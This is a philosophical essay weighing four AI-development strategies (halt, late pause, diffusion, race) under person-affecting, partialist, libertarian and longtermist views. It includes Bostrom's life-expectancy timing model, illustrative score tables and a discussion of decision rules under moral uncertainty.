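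Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which his assumed rate of safety progress drops. The planner should stop waiting when safety work slows down, so the exact lengths mostly reflect his assumptions about when that happens. The preference for pausing late is more robust because it does not depend on the exact rates.

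The model can also favour reaching the capability sooner. If the capability is ten years away by default, safety work until then removes 5% of the risk each year, and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to get there immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch then comes 8.7 years earlier than it would without intervention. In this model, the years before the capability are a poor time to wait because people keep dying and safety work is slow.

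A cure for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose the capability for superintelligence exists today with a 50% risk, and safety work follows the pattern above. If death rates fell to those of a healthy twenty-year-old at the same time, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the planner also discounted at 1.5% instead of 3%. If near-superintelligent systems instead doubled the death rate by making the world more dangerous, a planner facing a 20% risk would shorten the pause from 1.3 years to under seven months.

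One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a cure is, although he admits it could push the best launch date back considerably. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that if weaker AI could speed it up, this would be another reason to pause late. The missing estimate is a large gap in the argument, especially for a supporter of the diffusion plan, who hopes to get much of the medical benefit without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

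### The old, the young and the badly off

An average over all living people hides a conflict between them. People who are old or seriously ill may not live to see a late launch, and those whose lives are miserable have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom concludes that both groups should usually want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, at least if they consider only their own interests.

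Bostrom's numbers imply an extreme version of this. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that he expects after a successful launch. If only the length of her life counts, she loses nothing by waiting another year, and she should keep waiting as long as the launch is getting safer and she is still young. In a footnote, Bostrom worries that the launch may never happen if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, because each new group may find its own reasons to postpone it.

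Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that their view usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor gain most from haste. People in the poorest countries have fewer years left on average than people in the richest, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower.

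The old have fewer years left but have already lived more, so whether they are worse off depends on how one counts. Bostrom thinks years already lived should not weaken a person's claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty without a drug, and there is only one dose. The ten-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it. Counting total lifespan gives the two equal claims. In rich countries it also tends to favour the old, because the young can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

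The view that most favours waiting is what Bostrom calls the "full cup", on which dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, a launch offers old people little benefit and threatens the young with losing the years they would normally have had. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that old age seems unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it hardly shows how much they would value a seven-hundredth year.

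The models also assume that everyone gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years. In the launch-or-never model, a launch would still raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. A prioritarian should object to that launch unless the other benefits were very large, so priority for the worse off supports haste only if they share in the gains. Bostrom leaves the distribution of gains out of his analysis.

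### Objections

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The launch-or-never model therefore gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as the certain death of 97% of people. One reader objected that most of us would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years, and that the gamble must be at least as bad. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain deaths to the gamble, the reader argued, because the survivors could rebuild.

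Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may be worse than letting a technology develop, even if the results are the same, and that the certain deaths would leave victims and survivors very unequal. These replies weaken the inference from one deal to the other, but the basic difficulty remains that a total of expected life-years doesn't reflect whether anyone is left. Strict believers in person-affecting views will accept that, but for everyone else it is a reason to give such views less than full credence.

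Another reader pointed out that death may not be the worst result, since a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models treat failure as death, with a value of zero from then on. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good, the limit in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

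The most damaging objection is that living people care about more than how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, wrote that they also care about their children's happiness, about the world not ending and about living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours delay but concern for one's parents favours haste, and his paper suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. No similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom would leave that wish to a separate analysis of existential risk, but a person-affecting view can hardly ignore it if the view counts what living people want.

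Readers disagreed about how strong this wish is. One cited nuclear waste rules that require planning centuries ahead as evidence that it is strong. Another thought it was weaker, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the simplest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

Even a weak wish to help future generations would change the best launch date. One reader reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,008 and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Every launch date in the table moved at least four years later, and many moved ten to twenty. Life expectancy changes slowly near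 its maximum, so each person gives up comparatively little of it for a large gain in safety. Because the dates move so easily, the model is not a reliable way to choose between waiting months and waiting ten years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper abhorrent. He points out that in some cells the recommendation is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. This is true only of cells where waiting brings no safety at all. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study living people first and leave future generations for later work that may come too late. He sees the opening disclaimer as "a kind of deniability clause".

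Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches. Life expectancy calculations can't settle whether a launch needs consent, since it could benefit people on average and still be something nobody had the right to impose on them.

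Bostrom said he was not defending the person-affecting stance as correct or as his overall view. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or a caucus in a moral parliament. He also advised readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. Critics replied, with some justification, that the paper often omits these caveats. In the conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future generations do not count.

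### People who will exist in any case

Bostrom counts people who exist now, but many person-affecting views also count those who will exist whatever we choose. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* describes a strict rule of this sort, which compares whole futures and ignores happy people who don't exist in every one. The rule keeps a planner from accepting a series of trades that each look harmless but together leave the planner worse off, though the rule has other problems, according to the essay.

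Applied to AI plans, the strict rule adds almost nobody to Bostrom's count. Children who would be born in 2040 will never exist if a launch in 2030 kills everyone. Even without a catastrophe, the choice between a halt and a race would change who meets whom and when, so within a few years mostly different children would be born under each plan.

A looser version counts the next generation as a group, whoever its members turn out to be. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate nearly four billion would be born over thirty years. If Ana counted them among those who lose from a catastrophe, she would switch to the halt at a risk of about 18% instead of 25%. But this fits the slogan poorly, because after a catastrophe there is nobody for whom their absence is worse.

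### The four plans

For a planner who counts only living people, the late pause usually ranks first, followed by the race, diffusion and the halt. When the risk is around 1%, the best length for the pause is often zero, which makes the late pause the same as the race. When the risk is higher, the race gives up the easiest safety gains, and the people who would die as a result are alive today.

Diffusion could rank first if Kapoor and colleagues are right that no sudden leap is coming, or if gradual medical progress cures ageing anyway. If that progress added only twenty years to the average life, people could still expect 1,400 more years with superintelligence, compared with 60 without it, and under the simplest model launching would be better at any risk below about 96%.

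The halt needs more favorable assumptions to rank well. It rises when the risk is high and safety work is slow but steady, especially for planners who discount the future, hold the full-cup view or give extra weight to the young. It also rises if researchers can learn about as much from weaker systems as from the real one, since a late pause then has no special advantage.

Ana and Ben could both choose the late pause and still disagree about when to end it. As before, Ben would end it once another month of pausing cut the risk by less than about one in sixty billion. At today's death rates, Ana would end it once the monthly cut fell below about one in 1,700.

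## How partialist and libertarian views score the plans

Ana and Ben disagree about whether future people count, but both give equal weight to everyone they think counts. Few people live that way. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man should not have to work out whether morality permits him to choose her before he does so.

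Some partialist views permit a planner to give extra weight to the people she is close to but don't require it. She may set that loyalty aside, so these views never rule out the impartial plan. Partialist views that require loyalty do rule out some plans, but which ones depends on whether the loyalty is to family, country or species.

### Family

In the discussion of *The standard case for delaying AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, the author said that caring about relatives, friends and other living people makes a pause less attractive, because faster medical progress could save them. A critic in their mid-twenties replied that they were unlikely to die in the next twenty years and so would gain from slowing down. The author answered that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and asked whether the critic had no old relatives to care about.

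A man with an eight-year-old daughter and a 75-year-old mother has reasons on both sides. Suppose he agrees with Ana and Ben that building now carries a 10% risk and that a thirty-year halt would lower it to 2%. Suppose also that a one-year late pause would lower it to 5%, that his daughter has a 3% chance of dying from other causes over thirty years, and that his mother has a 3% chance of dying in the next year. The table gives each person's chance of dying before superintelligence arrives or when it does.

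| Plan | Daughter | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10% | 10% |
| One-year late pause | 5% | 8% |
| Thirty-year halt | 5% | Nearly 100% |

The halt is about as good for his daughter as the late pause, but his mother would have to live to 105 to see it end. Without the late pause, he would have to choose between building now and halting, and he would halt only if his daughter's survival mattered to him about 18 times as much as his mother's.

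This calculation treats his mother's death at ninety as a loss that building might have prevented. On the full-cup view, her death at that age is hardly a loss, and he mainly owes her the years she would have had anyway. Building now puts those years at risk, so he could support the halt for her sake too.

A planner for the whole world shouldn't favour her own mother, but she might respect everyone's loyalty to their own relatives. Nearly everyone alive is some living person's child, parent or sibling, so adding up those loyalties gives something like Ana's equal concern for the living.

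### Country

Bostrom, replying to critics of his timing paper, pointed out that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. One critic agreed but added that a country is also lost if everyone in it dies. A patriot therefore has reason to fear both defeat and catastrophe, and these fears can support opposite plans.

Suppose a patriot gives a value of 1 to her country winning the race, 0.2 to living under a rival's superintelligence, 0.6 to carrying on under a verified halt, and 0 to catastrophe. The race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whoever wins, and the halt carries 2%. If her country's chance of winning is *w*, the race is worth

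0.8 × [*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)],

and the halt is worth 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59. She should want to race only if *w* is above about 67%.

Two rivals who share these values and agree about the odds can't both have a 67% chance of winning, so at least one of them should prefer the halt. If they race anyway, it may be because each expects to win. If the risk of catastrophe were above about 41%, even a country certain of winning should prefer the halt.

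The other explanation is that neither trusts the halt. A country with a 60% chance of winning gets about 0.54 from the race, slightly less than it gets from a halt that everyone obeys. But suppose a rival that cheated would certainly finish first, with the same 20% risk of catastrophe. Then the country should agree to the halt only if the chance of cheating is below about 10%. These values are invented, but inspections matter more generally, because a patriot who would gladly sign a verified treaty may have good reason to refuse an unverified one.

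Most countries have no leading AI developer and almost no chance of winning. Patriots in those countries should prefer the halt, or else diffusion, which would at least let their firms and public services use what others invent.

### The human species

Williams also defended loyalty to the species. He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that things would go better if they removed us, and he thought a human who weighed their case impartially would be overlooking the question of whose side to take.

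*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974), the best-known modern defence of libertarianism, left a similar question open. Most people believe that nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Nozick asked whether this rule forbids all such sacrifices or only sacrifices for beings at our own level. He imagined aliens who pass through every human stage of moral development and then fourteen more, which they can't explain to us. These aliens say that they may sacrifice us to preserve their higher capacities. Both versions of the rule fit every case that people have actually faced, so we can't use ordinary moral experience to decide which one is right. AI successors with richer lives than ours would be the first real case in which the two versions differ.

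Like Barnett, *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that such successors could make up for much of the value lost if humanity went extinct. Someone loyal to the human species can accept this and still want to prevent human extinction. She would give a low value to *r*, the relative value of an AI civilization in the longtermist inequality, no matter how well the AI systems lived.

The essay compared this loyalty to the kind of nationalism that values the nation above its people, and gave critics a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over. In the second, everyone alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. The author expected most people to choose the first.

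They probably would, but the case involves weighing the survival of the species against a century of happiness and two years of misery, so it shows only that people don't put survival above everything else. A critic of Bostrom suggested a cleaner test, in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. This separates the end of humanity from suffering and early death. The critic was confident that practically any elected politician would call this outcome extremely catastrophic, though that is a guess.

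The table gives the most natural ranking for each loyalty.

| Loyalty | Plans, best first | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly or ill relatives | Late pause, race, diffusion, halt | A relative with months to live favours the race |
| Young children | Halt and late pause about equal, diffusion, race | The halt falls if it brings other dangers |
| A country likely to win | Race, late pause, diffusion, halt | A long lead favours the late pause, and a very high risk favours the halt |
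| A country likely to lose | Halt, diffusion, late pause, race | The halt falls if rivals can cheat |
| The human species | Halt, late pause, diffusion, race | The halt falls if covert projects continue |

### Liberty as a good and rights as limits

Libertarians can build their concern for freedom from interference into a moral view in two ways. They can treat liberty as a good, like health, which a planner should promote and may trade against other goods. Or they can treat rights as limits on what she may do, whatever she is trying to promote, which Nozick calls side constraints. He illustrates the difference with a mob that is killing people and burning down part of a town. If punishing an innocent man would calm the mob, someone who wants as few rights violations as possible should punish him, while someone who treats rights as side constraints must refuse.

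Nozick refuses because people lead separate lives. We accept pain at the dentist's because we benefit later. But when a government sacrifices one person for society, the benefit goes to other people, not to a larger being called society, and the victim has lost the only life he has.

Suppose a halt would require jailing ten thousand researchers, and without a halt there is a 10% chance that a small group uses superintelligence to enslave everyone. A planner who treats liberty as a good compares ten thousand prisoners with an expected 800 million slaves and chooses the halt. A planner who treats rights as side constraints may stop people who are violating others' rights, but she may not jail people who have done nothing wrong, regardless of those numbers. She therefore has to decide whether building a dangerous AI system violates others' rights.

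### The case against a halt

Nozick wrote in a later book that a society should use coercion only to make people respect negative rights, meaning rights against interference (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). A broad halt would go much further. It would restrict a student who trains a model, a merchant who sells chips and a mathematician who publishes a better algorithm, even though none of them has harmed anyone and most never would.

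Libertarians also object to using force to enforce the ban. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason criticizes supporters of a halt for claiming that their measures would barely affect daily life or state power. The same supporters would have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. An airstrike could also kill guards and technicians who had threatened nobody.

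Enforcement would probably have to expand from a few large data centres to small firms and private homes as dangerous systems came to need less hardware. The enforcement agency's staff would have an interest in keeping it running, and a later government could use it for other purposes.

One of the strongest arguments for such an agency comes from Huemer (2020), a philosopher who until recently knew of no very strong argument against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny*, he observes that technology keeps getting cheaper and more powerful, and that people can use almost any of it to do harm. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Huemer doubts that governments could identify every dangerous technology in advance, or that defences would keep up, since destroying things is usually cheaper than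 protecting them. He concludes that the remaining option is to watch everyone all the time, including officials, and asks readers to suggest a better one.

One reader replied that the state has been the most effective tool yet invented for ruining whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this did not reduce the danger from individuals. His argument also counts against the diffusion plan, which gives powerful systems to the most people. Its supporters have to show that defences can keep pace after all.

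### The case against racing

A developer who races exposes everyone else to a risk of death, and few of them have agreed to it. Nozick doesn't think imposing a risk without consent always violates rights. Driving and running trains also endanger strangers, and a society that banned all such risks would have little freedom left. But he found no principled way to separate permissible risks from impermissible ones. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so its followers can't say that only large harms count. Even a tiny chance of death seems worse than losing a penny. This difficulty matters most for very small risks. Any limit a libertarian is likely to propose would forbid a 10% chance of killing everyone.

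Nozick lists three ways a society can treat a risky act: forbid it, permit it if the people it actually harms receive compensation, or permit it if everyone exposed to the risk receives compensation. Compensating only the victims is useless if the harm is extinction. Liability has a similar weakness for smaller disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that once the damage exceeds what a company can pay, a larger disaster costs the company nothing more. The article proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. Such damages would make companies more careful, provided that a modest accident happens before a catastrophe does.

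In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares calls it "an indirect form of probabilistic theft" to risk other people's property or lives without being able to cover the loss. He argues that a developer who can't cover it should pay premiums to everyone individually in advance, since a dead person can't collect.

Readers found several difficulties. One estimated what AI companies would owe, using experienced forecasters' figure of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valuing the world at twenty times its yearly output. The result was about $100 billion a year, which the reader noted left out the value of human life. At the 10% risk that Ana and Ben assume, the same formula gives about $2.6 trillion a year. Another reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse any sum if already worth $50 million. One person who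 refused any sum could block the whole project. A third objected that officials would have to judge which activities cause expected harm, and could use that power against almost anything. Soares said that he was stating a principle, not offering a workable policy. Haggstrom conceded that a strict consent requirement would amount to a ban in practice.

The legal scholar Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, offered a way to justify imposing everyday risks on people without compensating them. Each of us lets others endanger us slightly by driving, and in return we may do the same to them. This exchange doesn't justify a race to superintelligence, because a few companies endanger billions of people who have no comparable risk to impose in return.

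People who ban a risky act can also owe compensation to those they restrict. In Nozick's example, a society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, although he might never have hurt anyone. Because almost everyone drives, the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, and the people it makes safer should compensate him. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process but still has other ways to make a living. Training the largest AI systems is much more like using that process than like driving. If a ban covered only that training, the people it protected would owe the companies little, but if it extended to ordinary computing, they would owe compensation to a great many people.

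Some libertarians justify stopping AI developers as self-defence. One of Soares's readers imagined that you learn from your neighbour's diary and a delivery of strychnine that he plans to poison you. You could use some force before he acted, because a reasonable person would be nearly certain of the danger. But AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and a 10% risk is far from certainty. Some libertarians conclude that a risk of accident is not aggression at all. This seems hard to accept, since it would protect someone who endangered a whole city for profit as long as he meant no harm.

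Libertarians would have further objections if a government ran the race, because it might tax people to fund the project, take over private data centres and forbid companies to sell abroad or publish their research. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick fails to justify even a minimal state. A libertarian convinced by this would see the same defect in a national race and a state-enforced halt, since both rely on a state that Nozick's argument does not justify.

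The libertarian ranking therefore depends on what counts as a violation. If imposing a serious risk of death counts, the race is forbidden. A late pause is also forbidden unless building and testing the system is safe, and a halt aimed only at the dangerous projects is legitimate defence. If only deliberate aggression counts, diffusion ranks first, the halt ranks last, and private companies may race as long as the state isn't involved. A planner who treats liberty as a good would compare each plan's risk of lasting tyranny, and could reasonably favour diffusion because it divides power, or the halt because it prevents anyone from acquiring too much.

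### Why a prohibition is hard to score

Someone who is unsure whether any of these views is right may want to give each plan a number. Scoring a violation of an absolute prohibition as minus infinity would reflect the idea that no benefit can make up for it, but would make it impossible to rank the plans under that view. Every plan has some chance of violating somebody's rights, and any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so all four plans would score minus infinity. If the planner had any credence in the prohibition, each plan's overall score would also be minus infinity, regardless of how it scored under the other views.

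Ranking the plans by their chance of a violation, and using benefits only to break ties, avoids the infinities. But it would forbid driving a friend to the airport for the sake of a pleasant holiday. Applying the prohibition only when a violation is certain would forbid almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the example of a rule that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts can never punish anyone if they need complete certainty of guilt, and they will almost certainly punish some innocent people if they accept less.

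One common repair is to add a probability threshold. The view might forbid any act with more than a 5% chance of killing innocent people, and let benefits decide below that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises two problems. The choice of 5% over 4% is arbitrary, and separate acts can each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it. Suppose twenty laboratories each run an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. The threshold permits each of them, although together they create a risk of about 18%. It forbids a single project with a 10% risk, which is safer than the twenty combined.

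Some philosophers reply that the threshold should apply to the risk each person bears, not to the total chance of wronging somebody. This helps when different acts endanger different people, but not with AI catastrophe, because every laboratory endangers the same eight billion people. The planner would do better to apply the threshold to each plan's whole risk, which at least keeps developers from splitting a forbidden risk into permitted pieces.

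The other repair combines a large finite penalty with a ceiling on benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000 points. An act certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10% risk of killing one. In general, if benefits can't exceed *b* and the penalty for a violation is *K*, the greatest permissible risk is *b*/*K*.

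This produces usable scores, but the planner still has to decide how to count victims. Suppose the penalty for coercing an innocent person is 200 points, and a halt would coerce a million such people. If each penalty applies once per plan, the race loses 10% of the 1,000-point penalty for killing, or 100 points. The halt loses 200 points for coercion and 20 for its remaining 2% risk of catastrophe, so the race scores better, assuming equal benefits. If each penalty applies once per victim, the race loses 800 billion points and the halt about 160 billion, so the halt scores better. Counted this way, the highest permissible risk of killing everyone is about one in 80 billion, and both plans far exceed it. Counting each victim seems closer to Nozick's emphasis on separate lives, though he rejected this kind of adding up.

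Huemer reads Nozick as an absolutist, but in a footnote Nozick leaves open whether side constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. A planner for the AI transition has to answer it. If the constraints may be violated, she could coerce innocent researchers to prevent human extinction, but a supporter of the race could claim the same exception for the nearly two billion people who would die during a thirty-year halt.

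## One table of scores and the simplest rules

A planner who can't decide among the four families of values needs to see how each one scores the same plans. The example in this section gives those scores, and we use it to try out different decision rules. The numbers are invented.

### The example

| Plan | Risk of catastrophe | Delay before launch | Expected remaining years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
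| Halt | 10% | 50 years | 390 |
| Late pause | 15% | 7 years | 1,005 |
| Diffusion | 20% | 5 years | 993 |
| Race | 30% | None | 980 |

Every plan here ends with superintelligence, which arrives immediately under the race and after fifty years under the halt. Each plan's risk covers everything that could go wrong under it, so the halt's 10% includes the risk from covert projects during the halt and from the launch at the end.

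The longtermist value of a plan is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, which ranges from 90% for the halt down to 70% for the race. This leaves out the losses from delay, which are negligible on the longtermist view, and the quality of the future, which may be significant.

The last column comes from Bostrom's life-expectancy model, in which one person in 40 dies each year before the launch and one in 1,400 afterwards. Under the late pause, people live for an average of about six years of the seven-year wait. They also have an 84% chance of surviving until the launch, and the launch has an 85% chance of giving them another 1,400 years on average. That adds about 999 years, for a total of 1,005.

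To put the views side by side, the next table rescales each view's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 100. In the longtermist row, for example, the late pause's 85% is three quarters of the way from 70% to 90%, so it scores 75.

| View | Credence | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 40% | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Person-affecting | 30% | 0 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
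| Partialist (national) | 15% | 0 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Libertarian | 15% | 0 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

The scores in the last two rows are stipulated rather than calculated. The national row suits a patriot whose country will probably win a race, and the libertarian row suits someone who thinks only deliberate aggression violates rights. Other patriots and libertarians would need different scores.

Giving every view the same range is a choice, and a planner who adds the rows together will have to defend it.

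The person-affecting row is also less reliable than it looks, because the model overstates how many people die during a wait. With today's death rate of about 0.8% a year, the late pause would still come first and the halt last, but diffusion would drop to 79 and the race to 38. That rate is too low for a fifty-year wait, so a realistic rate is somewhere between it and Bostrom's. The example keeps Bostrom's rate for simplicity.

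### When the facts change the conflict

In the example, longtermists want the halt, while people who count only the living prefer almost every other option. Changing the risks can remove this conflict or make it worse. The next table gives expected remaining years of life for three sets of risks, with the delays unchanged.

| Risks, in the order of the columns | Halt | Late pause | Diffusion | Race |
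|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% | 390 | 1,005 | 993 | 980 |
| 20%, 80%, 85%, 90% | 349 | 241 | 190 | 140 |
| 1%, 1.2%, 1.5%, 2% | 426 | 1,168 | 1,222 | 1,372 |

In the high-risk case, the halt is best for people alive today, even though most of them would die before it ended. Longtermists also prefer it, since it offers an 80% chance of survival and no other plan offers more than 20%. The patriot should probably prefer it too. With the values we gave her in the last section, a halt with a 20% risk is worth 0.48, and a race with a 90% risk is worth at most 0.1, even if her country is certain to win. A planner who believed these risks could focus on making a halt work without settling which moral view was right.

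In the low-risk case, the best option on the person-affecting view changes from the late pause to the race, because waiting several years now adds less than one percentage point of safety. Longtermists still prefer the halt, so the two views disagree more sharply than before.

The rescaled longtermist row would now read 100, 80, 50 and 0, much as it did in the original case, although the difference between the best and worst plans has shrunk from 20 percentage points to one. The rescaled table therefore doesn't show that longtermists now have far less to gain from getting their way.

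### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Some philosophers would leave the credence column out of the table. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, accepts that doubts about facts affect what we should do. In one of her cases, Barbara has promised to practise at a shooting range but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, because she might kill someone.

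Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her brother, but he has heard a speaker say that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong. Bob now thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right. If a small chance of a grave wrong can outweigh a large chance of a lesser one, he should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should clearly keep it. Bob knows that breaking it would mean treating his daughter worse because she is female, and in Harman's view, his doubts about whether that is wrong don't change what he owes her.

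Harman's main argument is about blame. If people should act on their own moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false morality should act on it, and we can't blame him for doing what he should. But a man who kills innocent people out of sincere loyalty to his Mafia family surely deserves blame. Harman concludes that what we should do usually depends on our factual beliefs and on the true morality, whatever we think that is. On this view, the risks would still matter to the AI planner, but if the longtermist view is true, she should choose the halt however much she doubts that view.

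In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) likewise denies that moral recklessness is a special kind of wrong. He argues that people who tried to avoid it would need an unattractive motive, which Michael Smith calls "moral fetishism". They would care about doing right as such, when they ought to care about the people their actions affect. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), Weatherson extends the argument, holding that what matters is living up to the correct principles, even if they aren't one's own.

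The charge of fetishism doesn't fit our planner very well. She cares about the people alive now and the generations that might follow, and is unsure how much weight to give each. MacAskill and colleagues add that a good person can care both about doing right and about the people affected. They also note that Weatherson concedes that it isn't fetishistic to avoid an act because it might be cowardly.

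On blame, MacAskill and colleagues agree that being certain is not enough to excuse someone, but they think a person has an excuse if she has done her best to work out what is right. Harman anticipates this and imagines gangsters who have thought about morality as much as most people do, have taken the arguments against them seriously and have still gone wrong. She would blame them anyway. Perhaps we should, but that only tells us how to judge other people. Someone who doesn't know the true morality still has to decide what to do. *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* (Sepielli 2017) describes acting on one's credences as one's "best try" at doing what there is objective reason to do. Even if a gangster's best try is appalling and we blame him for it, the idea of a best try can still be useful to the rest of us.

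The sceptics also need a sharp line between factual and moral doubt, and people often can't say which kind they have. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who won't eat anything that is a person and isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make a creature a person. If only factual doubt counts, she has to find out which kind she has before she can decide whether to eat chicken. A planner who is unsure whether digital minds matter could be in the same position.

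Bob's case is still uncomfortable for anyone who rejects scepticism. The natural reply is that he trusts the speaker far more than he should, and that only reasonable credences should guide us. Harman answers that if we can be justified in believing what others tell us, some people will be justified in believing terrible things. So it is reasonable to let credences guide the choice of an AI strategy, but doing so doesn't protect us if our credences are bad to begin with.

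### Following the most likely view

Once the planner decides to take her credences into account, she needs a rule for using them, and she may be unsure which rule is right. MacAskill and colleagues consider the worry that this leads to an infinite regress, with doubts about rules, then about rules for choosing rules, and so on. They reply that people can consider only a few such levels, and that a person can act on the rule at the first level where she has no doubts.

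The simplest rule, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", is to follow the moral view one finds most likely. Our planner has 40% credence in the longtermist view and less in any other, so she chooses the halt. Many people seem to live this way, calling themselves libertarians or utilitarians and doing what their theory recommends. The rule is easy to apply, since she needs to look at only one row of the table. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule leads to consistent choices over time and never requires comparing the units of different theories.

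But the other three views all rank the halt last, so the planner has chosen a plan that she is 60% sure is the worst of the four. If she moved slightly more than five points of credence from the longtermist view to the person-affecting one, she would choose the late pause under the same rule, and hardly anyone knows their own moral credences that precisely.

The rule's choice can change even if her beliefs don't. Longtermism comes in several versions, and two of them, the one that puts survival first and the easygoing one, can both favour the halt. If she lists them separately at 20% each, the person-affecting view becomes her favourite at 30%, and the rule again chooses the late pause. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a more extreme example. Someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% sure of egoism, which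 tells people to pursue only their own interests. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so the rule chooses egoism.

To prevent this, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the planner is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This doesn't help her much. A longtermist who could accept a permanent halt disagrees with one who wants humanity to reach the stars, so their theories would still count as two. Most other theories would split in the same way, and her favourite might end up with only 1% or 2% of her credence.

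Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks the defender can still reply that if critics believe certain versions belong together, they must think there is a natural way to group theories, and the rule can adopt it. But critics can see that ten kinds of utilitarianism belong together without having a principle for deciding where the group ends, and the rule can't be applied without one.

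The rule also follows the favourite view alone when that view is nearly indifferent between the options. A planner whose favourite was the longtermist view that values AI successors exactly as much as humans would have to choose based on a few billionths of the future's value, whatever her other views implied about the billions of people alive today. Gustafsson and Torpman use the second most likely view to break exact ties, but a difference of a billionth is enough to prevent a tie.

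### Choosing the option most likely to be right

Another rule, "my favourite option", adds up the credence behind each plan and picks the one most likely to be right. In the original example, it picks the halt again, with 40%. The late pause has 30%, and diffusion and the race have 15% each.

If the planner splits the longtermist view into two versions that both favour the halt, the halt keeps its 40%. The result changes only if the versions favour different plans. For example, if half of her longtermist credence went to the fussy version, which favours diffusion, diffusion would lead with 35% and the halt would fall to 20%. That seems reasonable, because she would really have changed what she believes.

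The two rules also give different answers in the low-risk case. The person-affecting view then favours the race, as the national view already did, and the two views have a combined credence of 45%. My favourite option therefore selects the race, while my favourite theory still selects the halt.

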